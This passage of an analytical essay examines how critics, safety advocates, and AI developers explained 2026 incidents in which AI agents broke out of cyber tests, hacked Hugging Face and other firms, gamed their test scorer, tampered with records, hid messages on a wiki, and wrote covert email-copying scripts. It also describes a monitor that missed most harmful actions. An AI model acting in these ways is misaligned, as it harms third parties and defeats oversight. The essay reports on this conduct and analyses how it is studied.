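If the critics are right, developers should test whether a model can copy itself and earn enough money to cover its running costs before they publish it. They should also release powerful models in stages, and keep the weights private if the results are bad enough. Legislators could make developers liable for skipping these steps. None of this would affect the 4,000 copies, because their weights are already public, so someone would still have to remove them from the servers.

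If the advocates are right, money and attention should go to catching whoever launched the agents, securing the servers and giving defenders better models. That would help against the present outbreak, whichever model it used. It would also leave developers free to publish more capable models every few months, which defenders would have to keep up with.

A ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models would do little, whichever explanation is right. Amodei points out that legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing a model. He would rather test every sufficiently capable model, but admits that the tests would need to be global, so China would have to take part.

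Testing is also where the two sides could most easily agree, because developers can partly measure marginal risk. A developer could give the same replication task to its new model, the best existing open model and a closed one. If the new model did no better than the existing open one, the developer would have good evidence that releasing it would add little risk. If the new model was the first that could sustain a population of agents, and the developer published it anyway, the charge of recklessness would be hard to answer.

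## The story of AI agency, and whether safety advocates should tell it

In the AI agency story, the outbreak is the result of the agents' own behaviour, rather than of a human decision as in the stories about criminals, pranksters, foreign states and open weights. Safety advocates, who campaign or do research to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, have a lot to gain from telling this story because they have predicted such behaviour for years. They would also lose a lot if they later had to retract it.

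### What "gone rogue" can mean

People who say that agents have gone rogue may be making any of three claims:

- The agents acted without orders. Nobody told them to do what they did.
- The agents pursued goals of their own. They worked towards something that neither the launcher nor the developer wanted, and changed their methods when something got in the way.
- The agents have minds. They have experiences, or want and believe things as people do.

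Software can act without orders even if it has no goals and no mind. Two badly designed email accounts can answer each other's automatic replies all weekend, though nobody ordered the messages and neither account has a goal. Software can also have a goal without having a mind. A chess program works towards checkmate and changes its plan after every move, though few people think it experiences anything. Its programmers gave it that goal, but a goal that arose by accident in training wouldn't require a mind either.

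The evidence is strong that the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face acted without orders, because their instructions allowed them to exploit only one specified weakness. The evidence that they had goals of their own is mixed. METR used AI systems to sort the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, though the investigators had no time to check the results carefully. Of these, 97 showed interest in the test's scorer, so they were still trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set. Only 21 showed interest in helping other agents, which comes closer to a goal of their own because it wasn't part of the task.

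None of this is evidence that the agents have minds. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* explains that safety researchers who call an agent rogue don't mean it has become conscious.

### What advocates and sceptics said in 2026

Most advocates emphasised that the agents had acted without orders. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, called the attack a wake-up call about loss of control. He told Fortune that no human was in the loop and that "it was not intended, and it caused real-world harm" (*OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, 2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute wrote that "the AI itself was the attacker", according to Common Dreams. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, called the summer's incidents "in a sense" AI's first felony, as The Week's *How worried should we be about rogue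 AI agents?* reports.

Campaigners also drew conclusions about much more powerful systems. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI used the attack to renew his call for an international ban on developing superintelligence (Klonick, 2026, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*). In November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked a summit in India, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" He said that significant losses of control were already happening and could easily spread to financial markets, according to Hindustan Times.

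The investigators from METR and Redwood Research were more restrained in their joint report, which concluded that the agents METR had studied "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, went further in a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), writing that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

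Sceptics mostly denied that the agents had goals or minds. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue'*, Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor, said that the models "didn't develop their own agenda". He compared them to a dog that fetches a ball from the park because somebody left the gate open. Daniel Hulme, who runs an AI safety company, said in the same article that only humans have intent. Neither remark is evidence that anyone ordered the attack. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the agent "was asked to do something, and it did it", which is only partly right because the instructions had ruled out other methods.

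Olle Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, accepts most of Buckley's facts but thinks his conclusion is misleading. He compares the agents to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the whole world into paperclips and kills everyone, although it never acquires an agenda of its own. If this AI hasn't "gone rogue", hearing that an agent hasn't gone rogue shouldn't reassure anyone.

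### The argument for calling it misalignment at once

Suppose the security firm has just announced the example outbreak. An advocate might argue as follows:

1. The agents sought to survive, and nobody had asked them to.
2. That is misalignment.
3. The public will pay attention only briefly.
4. The misuse story will settle in people's minds if nobody opposes it.
5. So advocates should call the outbreak misalignment now.

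Nobody yet knows whether the agents sought survival without being told to. To find out, investigators would need to run them again without the instruction "keep running". The July attack is a poor precedent, because many of those agents put their own runs at risk. Another agent told one of them to go ahead with an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath". It went ahead, although a failed experiment would almost certainly have made it fail its task.

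If nobody asked for survival, "misalignment" is accurate in the broad sense. Scott Alexander makes this point about the July attack in *The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He grants that the agents were in some sense only doing what OpenAI had told them to do, but adds, "that's how misalignment was always going to work!" He argues that companies train agents to succeed at tasks, so the agents may come to pursue success in ways nobody intended.

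The word "misalignment" can still mislead. In Fortune, Peter Wallich, a former AI Security Institute official, said that safety researchers have been warning about misalignment, which the article defines as a model choosing actions that its user doesn't intend or desire. By that definition, an agent that escapes as the prankster running it hoped isn't misaligned, even if its developer objects, but an agent given a carelessly written task may be. Many people would probably take the word to mean that the agents had turned against humans.

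The claim that attention is brief is partly true. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran presented their AI Kill Switch Act the day after OpenAI's disclosure, so an early explanation can influence legislation. But an advocate who waited a few weeks would probably get another hearing, because attention kept returning. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported new incidents in August, METR published its findings three weeks later, and Russell was still discussing the attack in November. According to Hindustan Times, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. Some of the increase may reflect journalists looking harder.

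Cotra's reason for more urgency is that future agents may be better at hiding their activity and AI companies could play down the problem, so there might never be another warning this clear. That is a good reason to publicise evidence of misalignment, but it doesn't help an advocate decide whether 4,000 copies that everyone can already see are evidence of misalignment.

*Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan 2026) describes how the July attack at first looked like the work of a sophisticated criminal group. That misuse story did not last, because OpenAI came forward. The launcher of the example outbreak may never do so, and a false explanation is hard to dislodge when nothing replaces it. But a false story about misalignment would also be hard to dislodge. Advocates can also oppose the misuse story without offering a rival, by pointing out that nobody has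 found an order to commit fraud.

Safety advocates therefore have reason to speak early, because public attention is brief and a false story could take hold. Whether they should call the outbreak "misalignment" still depends on what the launcher and the agents did.

A calculation with invented values shows how confident an advocate would have to be. Suppose that calling the outbreak misalignment gains advocates 10 points of influence if they are right and costs them 20 if they have to retract it. If the probability that they are right is p, the claim is better than silence when

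10p − 20(1 − p) > 0, or p > 67%.

But advocates can also make a more careful statement early on. If that is worth 4 points whatever the cause turns out to be, p has to be above 80% for telling the agency story to be the better choice.

### Newport's case that the fault is negligence

Even if nobody asked the agents to survive, their goals may be the wrong thing to emphasise. The computer scientist Cal Newport begins *Has AI Gone Rogue?* with powerful AI systems that nobody expects to go rogue. Tesla's driving software doesn't decide to ignore traffic laws. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins. Cicero plays the negotiation game Diplomacy and doesn't ask its opponents for internet access.

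Newport thinks the agents in the 2026 incidents behaved differently because of how companies built them. The harness carried out whatever steps a language model proposed, sometimes for days. The model has learned to produce plausible text, and a plausible plan may break a rule that any junior engineer would understand. Companies know that the output is unpredictable, so Newport considers it "spectacularly negligent" to connect such a model to hacking tools and leave it unwatched. Newport also thinks talk of wayward machines keeps the public "scared instead of angry".

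Good evidence supports the charge of negligence. OpenAI took days to notice what its agents were doing. Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* also cites a Financial Times report that people had warned OpenAI its approach could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident".

Newport's comparison with other systems is weaker. AlphaFold can't break into a company because it only produces protein structures. Its clean record shows that narrow systems are easier to control, but it is little evidence of whether a general agent can acquire goals. One of his readers pointed out that the companies behind AlphaFold and Tesla's software have close ties to companies that build language models. If other planning methods worked as well for general tasks, the language model companies would have easy access to them.

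The plausible-text explanation also accounts for a single strange step better than for days of organised work. Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, compares long runs to a game of telephone, in which a message gets more garbled each time someone passes it on. But hundreds of the July agents kept working on the same problem, how to fool the scorer. Training by reward is a likely reason. Eryk Salvaggio, who rejects the word "rogue" in Cybernetic Forests, describes how developers reward models for text that leads to answers a computer can check. He and Alexander disagree less about how this training works than about what to call the result. Alexander thinks it gives models goals, while Salvaggio thinks it only steers the text they produce.

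Newport has a better case against quoting the agents' written reasoning as proof of a plot. The reasoning may not be what caused an agent's actions, and a model trained on science fiction may repeat its clichés. Another reader replied that describing agents as having goals can still help predict their behaviour. If the agents hadn't "believed" that the scorer would check their methods, they might never have tried many of the things they did. Philosophers call this the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because doing so predicts its behaviour, whether or not it has a mind. Researchers could test the prediction about the scorer by telling some agents that only the final answer counts.

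An incident can involve both negligence, a fault in what people did, and misalignment, a fault in how the system behaved. Even the dog in Buckley's comparison needed both an open gate and an urge to chase the ball. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes both, describing models "operating under reduced safeguards" whose actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

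Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* uses AISI's tests to argue for blaming both. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and the developers had trained the models against deception. One agent nevertheless continued a malicious campaign after noting that it was on "real GitHub". Better containment would not have removed this tendency, and agents sold to the public do have internet access.

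In the example outbreak, the launcher left the loop running unwatched. The developer only published the weights, so Newport's complaint about laboratories that run reckless experiments would not apply directly to the developer.

### Late evidence and the price of a retraction

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and METR's report appeared 36 days later. Cotra lists five things she had got badly wrong before the investigation. She had expected a few agents that escaped separately, but found 1,200 that had formed teams. She had doubted that they were exchanging messages, and had assumed that they wanted the answers to the test. She had not expected them to sacrifice their own chances for others or to tamper with their records. The investigators discovered the tampering on their second-to-last day.

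Alexander and Newport had both written in July that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers. METR's analysis later suggested that about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The mistake barely weakens either man's argument, because hacking a company to study a scorer is as misaligned as hacking it to get the answers, and leaving the agents unwatched is just as negligent in both cases.

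An advocate in the example outbreak would be in a worse position. Whether "misalignment" is the right word depends on whether the launcher ordered the copies to survive, which is the fact most likely to be learned late.

Minor details seem to be easy to correct. Alexander and Newport each did so without having to give up his main claim. When OpenAI revealed that the unreleased model was a research prototype, Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that he had been wrong to guess it was GPT-6. On 1 September, Newport added a correction to his account of how the "swarm" worked.

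Retracting a main claim could do much more damage. The post *Should we cry “wolf”?* describes shepherds who have spotted a wolf the size of a chihuahua. If they raise the alarm, the villagers will think they mean a big wolf and decide that they lied. Some readers similarly misread a prediction by Cotra. She had said that agents would probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, and these readers thought she meant that AI might take over the world in that time. She added an explanation on 30 August.

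The best evidence on warnings that prove wrong comes from weather forecasting. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter reported that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas that had had more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. But in a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, in which volunteers decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights, slightly fewer false alarms made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. They followed it more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast also gave the probability of frost.

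A weather service issues many warnings about a familiar danger, whereas an advocate would be explaining the cause of a single, unfamiliar event. People may also be less forgiving of a campaigner than of a forecaster. Still, the experiment suggests that advocates who think misalignment is 60% likely to be the cause should give that number. They would then have less to retract if they proved wrong.

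### Three statements about the example outbreak

An advocate might tell reporters "this is misalignment", "we do not yet know" or "whoever started it, nobody can stop it". Later findings would affect each statement differently.

| What investigators find | "This is misalignment" | "We do not yet know" | "Whoever started it, nobody can stop it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The launcher ordered the copies to survive and commit fraud | False | True when made | True only while removal fails |
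| The launcher set another task, and the agents kept going in order to finish it | True in the broad sense, if the launcher would have objected | True when made | True only while removal fails |
| A bug in the harness kept restarting the copies | Misleading, because the model's goals were not the cause | True when made | False if blocking the harness stops them |
| Training gave the model an unwanted tendency to keep itself running | True | True when made | True only while removal fails |
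| The launcher has a working off switch | Unaffected | Unaffected | False |
| Nobody ever recovers the first prompt, and reruns settle nothing | Unproven | Still true | True only while removal fails |

"We do not yet know" is the safest of the three, but it gives reporters little to write about and lawmakers nothing to do. Advocates who kept repeating it after reruns clearly pointed to one cause would also seem to be avoiding the answer.

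An advocate who says "Whoever started it, nobody can stop it" directs attention to the copies that are still running, which is useful whether the launcher was a thief or a prankster. But the advocate is also making a strong prediction. If defenders start removing copies faster than new ones appear, the outbreak will eventually end and the advocate will have been wrong.

The advocate could truthfully say "Nobody has stopped it yet" for as long as the copies kept running. The advocate could add that investigators don't know whether anyone told the agents to survive, and name the tests that would show it. The advocate could say all this early, and it would be accurate and specific enough to support a demand, for example that the security firm share the captured files with outside laboratories. An advocate who already had strong evidence of a trained tendency would have no reason to be so cautious.

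### What would follow if the agency story were true

If training gave the model a tendency to keep itself running, the developer should change the training, but this may be difficult. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, although it never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI thought the behaviour might come from training meant to protect models against injected instructions, but wasn't certain. If so, a safety measure caused a new problem. And if a model's weights are open, better training would help only future versions.

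Advocates of the agency story usually want outside evaluation too. Congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing after the July attack, according to The National (2026). In September, the leaders of Finland and Norway proposed that governments keep systems off the market if they fail safety and control tests. Klonick recommends independent audits, incident reports and liability for harm to outsiders, and notes that people can support these measures without believing in rogue models, because ordinary companies that cut corners are reason enough. An advocate can therefore argue for them before anyone knows what caused the outbreak.

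Klonick is more critical of kill switches, which she thinks respond to a story about machines being too powerful. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their own systems. That might have helped in July, but it would not stop copies running on downloaded weights.

A single outbreak is not enough to support the case for slower development. Advocates would have to show that such tendencies get more dangerous as models improve, and that researchers are not learning to correct them fast enough. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in the summer asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace development. Alexander welcomed the letter, but estimated that removing any one company from the race would slow progress by less than 10%. Justin Cappos, a professor quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, thinks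 competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own.

The agency story could also help the people responsible escape blame. Salvaggio worries that it hides human decisions and leaves what he calls a "system from nowhere". One critic quoted by The National had expected someone to go to prison over the July attack, and complained that the press was discussing "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. The experiments on blame give some support to this worry, since people blamed the user less when the AI itself had chosen the crime.

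Advocates can reduce that risk by naming the people involved whenever they describe what the agents did. In the example outbreak, a company published the model and somebody using a stolen identity started it. Both would be true even if the agents had chosen every fraud themselves.

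## How frontier developers explain incidents, and what they gain

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, usually have the best evidence of why their agents did harm, because they hold the logs, the weights and the training records. They also have a lot to gain or lose from the explanation, and the public often hears theirs first.

### What each explanation is worth

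A developer that blames misuse can present itself as another victim, and the obvious response is to catch the user. If it blames a testing partner, it can promise to supervise that partner more closely. If the agents ran on someone else's open model, it can support rules that mostly affect competitors. None of these explanations gives customers a reason to doubt the models the developer sells.

Misalignment is harder to admit, because a disposition that training produced may be present in every copy of a model, including the copies customers use. The admission could also help someone suing the company. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking consumer protection law, according to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models’ cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*. IBTimes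 UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

That sum would be negligible for OpenAI, though a court might count many more violations. Inc. Russia reports that California is also seeking court orders that would make the company change how it develops and tests models. Those could cost it far more.

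Developers can also benefit from admitting misalignment. Anthropic published a critical assessment of its own models in September, and *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) called it one of the year's "more uncomfortable self-assessments" by a major laboratory. If a company earns this kind of credit, people may believe its next explanation more readily.

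An incident can also advertise a model's ability, because a model that breaks into a well-defended company has shown a skill that security teams pay for. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack an unprecedented incident involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". It also sells access to a hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

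Constellation Research asked in the headline of *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* whether Anthropic's July disclosure was a real worry or marketing. The disclosure made poor marketing, because Anthropic said its models had used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and had found no complex flaws.

A developer that says the whole industry has the problem also strengthens the case for common rules, which would stop less careful rivals from overtaking it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed the company's incidents and called for a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development "as soon as possible". Lemieux and Abouzeid quote a similar statement from OpenAI that the industry hasn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer". Both companies may be sincere, but the rules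 would still suit large companies better than small ones if compliance were expensive.

### Deny, diminish or rebuild

The communication scholar Timothy Coombs studies what organisations say after something goes wrong. In "Protecting Organization Reputations During a Crisis" (Corporate Reputation Review, 2007), he sorted their main responses into three groups:

- deny: say there is no crisis, attack the accuser, or blame someone outside the organisation;
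- diminish: accept some connection, but say that the organisation meant no harm, could not control events, or did little damage;
- rebuild: apologise or offer compensation.

Coombs advises organisations to choose a response according to how responsible people will think they are. Denial suits a false rumour, and diminishing suits a first accident, such as an equipment failure. An organisation should rebuild if it could have prevented the harm, or if it has had similar accidents before, because people blame it more when it has a history of accidents.

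The theory describes what an organisation should do to protect its reputation, and companies may not follow it. Combined with the incentives above, though, it suggests that a developer will first blame something other than its model, then accept more responsibility as incidents accumulate or outsiders obtain evidence.

Misalignment is hard to place in this scheme because an incident looks like an accident if misalignment is an unsolved scientific problem, but the harm was preventable if the company knew about the problem and ran the model anyway. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, took the second view when he called the Hugging Face attack "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI". OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This reply both admitted misalignment and diminished the company's responsibility.

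Anthropic and OpenAI both eventually made more damaging admissions, in which they named particular decisions that had made the harm more likely.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and published its findings a week later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic had wrongly told the models in its prompt that they had no internet access, and it argued that this led them to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they attacked were simulated.

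Anthropic's explanation diminished its responsibility without denying it, in Coombs's terms. The company said that both it and Irregular, the partner whose test environment was misconfigured, could have prevented the incidents, and that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. It also contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's, noting that its models had used an open connection while OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to get out.

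The July post already contained some of the evidence against this explanation. The model Mythos 5 had written that publishing a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then reasoned its way to the conclusion that it was on a simulated one. Another model, Opus 4.7, identified its target as real and continued. The company had disclosed these facts but judged them less important than the faulty setup.

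On 31 August, Anthropic said the incidents reflected a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In September it called these problems biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, where it keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also withdrew part of its July argument, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed".

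The most important new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers cut the record of an incident at a chosen point, edited what the model could see, and ran the model again from there. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought nothing was real, clearer signs that the situation was real should have made it attack less often. These signs made it more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its behaviour hardly changed. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous, which means its beliefs had some influence.

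The researchers also showed other instances of Mythos 5 the results of individual steps, without the rest of the record. These instances were much more likely to recognise a real system. This comparison is weaker because they had not seen the false statement about internet access, which may account for some of the difference, rather than biased reasoning.

Resampling also cast doubt on the most encouraging part of the July post. Anthropic had reported, as a reason for cautious optimism, that its newest model, an internal research prototype, stopped its attack after realising that the target was real. When researchers reran the incident, the model usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck.

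Anthropic's July explanation relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs, and so did one of the company's automated monitors, which reviews records for dangerous behaviour after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

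Anthropic blames the July error on its wish to disclose quickly, which is plausible given the dates. But a company in a hurry may still settle too easily on the explanation that suits it, and nothing Anthropic has published can show how much that contributed to the error. Anthropic also had reasons to correct itself, since it had promised to publish the Mythos 5 record and was arranging for METR to investigate, and others might soon have found the problem.

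The September assessment also contains good news for the company. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer models Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high because an automated system was trying to provoke bad behaviour. No production model repeated the attack on Hugging Face in a simplified simulation.

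Anthropic made one admission that is hard to explain as public relations, since a plaintiff could quote it against the company. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. Training for the first included impossible tasks, on which the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. There was weak evidence that these tasks made the model lazy. Training for the second version left them out. That version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now believes that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably helped make the model unusually misaligned.

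The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed, but it has changed its view of whether the models behaved reasonably once they were outside.

### OpenAI's mixture of excuse and alarm

OpenAI could not easily blame a partner for the Hugging Face attack, because it had run the tests itself. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's August technical report, in which the company described the models' actions as "unintended" and a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. In Coombs's scheme this is an excuse, since it denies any intention to harm. The denial is true as far as anyone knows, but California's lawsuit doesn't depend on showing that OpenAI wanted the attack.

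On the same day, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, and added that many other companies' models, including open ones, would soon be as capable. OpenAI thus acknowledged that something serious had happened, but presented it as a problem for the whole industry. None of Coombs's three groups covers a company that makes its own crisis sound bigger.

OpenAI also gave details that were harder to present as problems its rivals shared. Attempts to cheat by probing the test infrastructure had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and training had then reinforced the behaviour. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent use the improvised message board and reach the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this observation was. OpenAI resumed the tests after that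 incident, and the attack followed within days.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI stressed that its products have protection the test models lacked. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states in a heading that the company's production safeguards would have detected the incident as unsafe. This may well be correct, but it also suggests to customers that they have little reason to worry.

OpenAI's handling of another incident shows how the word "misalignment" can make an event seem routine. Its agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely inactive German programming wiki, as a private message board. Independent researchers revealed this in September, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had not disclosed it separately. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that it considered the case "an instance of misalignment similar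 to the ones we'd shared". New York state assembly member Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress.

OpenAI published a new disclosure framework on 16 September, promising to err on the side of transparency. Its first reports covered six incidents, including one in which an agent had removed its "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

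OpenAI disclosed the case of the email-copying scripts on 18 November, two days after California sued. Contrary to the prediction, the company's first explanation this time tentatively blamed its own training. However, the admission did the company little harm, because the scripts never ran and the suspected training was itself a safety measure.

### Meta and Google

Both companies had used Irregular, and both spoke after journalists had found out. Willison (2026) quotes their press statements in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*. Meta confirmed on 5 August that its model Muse Spark had broken into another company's systems, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for the model's internet access. Blaming an outsider counts as denial in Coombs's scheme, but Meta also admitted that its model had exploited a security flaw, so its statement was partly an excuse.

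Anthropic had described the same kind of error as a misunderstanding "between us and our evaluation partner", which gives the company a share of the fault. OpenAI also reported in August that a misconfigured test at Irregular had let one of its models attack a real website. Since several customers described similar errors, Irregular's environments were very likely badly configured. The error explains how the models reached real systems, but not why some carried on after seeing evidence that the systems were real.

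Google learned in July that its Gemini models had broken into three companies in May during tests run by Irregular. It confirmed the break-ins on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said the incidents had not needed public disclosure because the models did no harm and stopped as soon as they recognised a real company. Coombs calls this "justification", playing down a crisis by saying the damage was small.

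Anthropic's research prototype also stopped, but it usually carried on when researchers reran the incident, which is a reason to test Google's claim. Google could rerun its three cases in the same way. If Gemini stopped nearly every time, Google's explanation would be much stronger.

### How well the record fits the prediction

| Company and incident | First explanation | Later explanation | Who checked it |
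|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber tests | Mostly a faulty setup | Faulty setup, biased reasoning and recklessness | Irregular joined the July review; METR agreed in September to investigate |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Its models broke out of a test | Misalignment that training had partly reinforced, and a missed warning | CrowdStrike advised OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' behaviour |
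| OpenAI, DseWiki | None until outsiders reported it; then, similar to cases already disclosed | Its disclosure practices needed to expand | Independent researchers found the activity |
| OpenAI, email scripts | Possibly a side effect of safety training | None known | No outside check known |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Irregular's misconfiguration | None known | No outside check known |
| Google, Gemini | No harm, and the models stopped | None known | No outside check known |

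Anthropic and Meta fit the first half of the prediction, because both initially emphasised the test environment. OpenAI's account of its separate incident at Irregular also fits. Its account of the Hugging Face incident fits less well, although OpenAI had no partner or outside user to blame there. Google mainly argued that little harm had been done.

The evidence fits the second half better. Of the four companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI had repeated incidents and outside investigators, and they accepted more responsibility. Meta and Google made brief statements and are not known to have revised them. But four companies are too few to separate the effect of outside scrutiny from that of time. Anthropic and OpenAI also investigated for weeks before they revised their accounts, and a longer investigation can change an honest explanation as well as a self-serving one.

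Outside checks also depend on the companies. Redwood Research says that OpenAI supplied the transcripts unredacted and its staff made time for questions while the company's understanding was still changing. In November, OpenAI announced a wider pilot programme for four outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can withhold material on security or intellectual property grounds.

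### What companies leave out

The table covers only publicly disclosed incidents. California alleges that by the time of the lawsuit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and a loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack.

Companies have not always published serious cases before minor ones. In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had rated two of the new cases "critical" but had not discovered or disclosed them until months after they happened. Independent researchers also found an undisclosed attack by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a library of shared code.

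Disclosures can omit details as well as incidents. Anthropic reported in October that its agents had been active on several websites but did not name the sites. The New York Times learned from two sources that the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department.

Counting disclosures is an unreliable way to compare companies, because only some incidents are found and disclosed. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found four serious incidents, while a company that never searched would have none to report. The known explanations may also be unusually good or bad, because nobody can examine the ones companies never had to give.

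If a company benefits from an explanation, that is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it doesn't make the explanation false. Blaming Irregular's misconfiguration suited its customers, and the misconfiguration almost certainly happened. An explanation that hurts the company can also be wrong, as OpenAI's guess about the email scripts may turn out to be.

### What a developer would say about the example outbreak

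There was no criminal to blame in the 2026 incidents. In the example outbreak, though, the model's developer could easily start by blaming misuse by the missing launcher. The table gives a prediction for a frontier developer in each of three versions of the case.

| Whose model the agents use | Likely first explanation | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own closed model | A criminal misused it; the company has closed the accounts, and its newer models are safer | The first full account names one of the company's own training or release decisions as a cause, before outsiders do |
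| A rival's closed model | The rival's safeguards or monitoring failed, and the industry needs common rules | The company runs the same test on its own model and announces that it behaves in the same way |
| Another developer's open model | Nobody can recall the weights, so capable models need tests or limits before release | The company mainly blames the launcher and says that a closed model would have worked as well |

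The prediction is strongest when an incident involves the developer's own model. There is only a little evidence for incidents involving a rival's model. Anthropic contrasted its incidents with OpenAI's in July, and in October the AI company Cohere announced that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sealed test. Developers disagree about open models. Anthropic would be more likely to give the third explanation than Meta, which publishes weights itself, or OpenAI and Google, which signed the July letter defending open weights.

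The best test of whether commercial interests shape a company's explanations would be to compare what it said about two similar outbreaks, one running on its own model and one on a competitor's. If it named the same causes and asked for the same remedies both times, its interests would explain little of what it said. The comparison would not show whether either explanation was true. If investigators recovered the first prompt and it contained instructions to commit the frauds, the developer would be right to blame misuse, even though that explanation also suited it best.

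## Security firms' claims about AI attackers and why experts doubt them

In the example outbreak, the public learns of the 4,000 copies from a security firm, which may also sell software that detects them. AI developers publish reports on attackers too, usually about people who misused the developers' models. Other experts have openly disbelieved several such reports, and they could disbelieve a true report of an outbreak as well.

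### What a threat report should contain

A threat report describes an attack so that other organisations can check whether the same attacker has been on their networks. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes a hacking specialist who writes as djnn on what these reports normally include. Researchers mostly look for four kinds of evidence:

- **Indicators of compromise**, which are traces that others can search for, such as internet addresses, domain names and file hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file.
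- **Samples** of the attacker's software, which rival firms can take apart.
- **Logs**, the dated records of what the attacker did and in what order.
- **Independent confirmation** from a victim, a government or another firm with its own evidence.

Showing that an attacker used AI is harder, because a victim sees only the results. The security firm Volexity handled this well in October 2025, when it reported that a group it calls UTA0388 was using language models. Volexity admitted that no single piece of evidence could prove this. It based its conclusion on the pace and variety of the attacks and on some nonsensical decisions, and it published indicators that others could check.

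### Why people suspect exaggeration

A security firm gains when customers believe a new kind of attacker has made their old defences useless. An AI developer's report on hackers who used its model can also serve as an advertisement.

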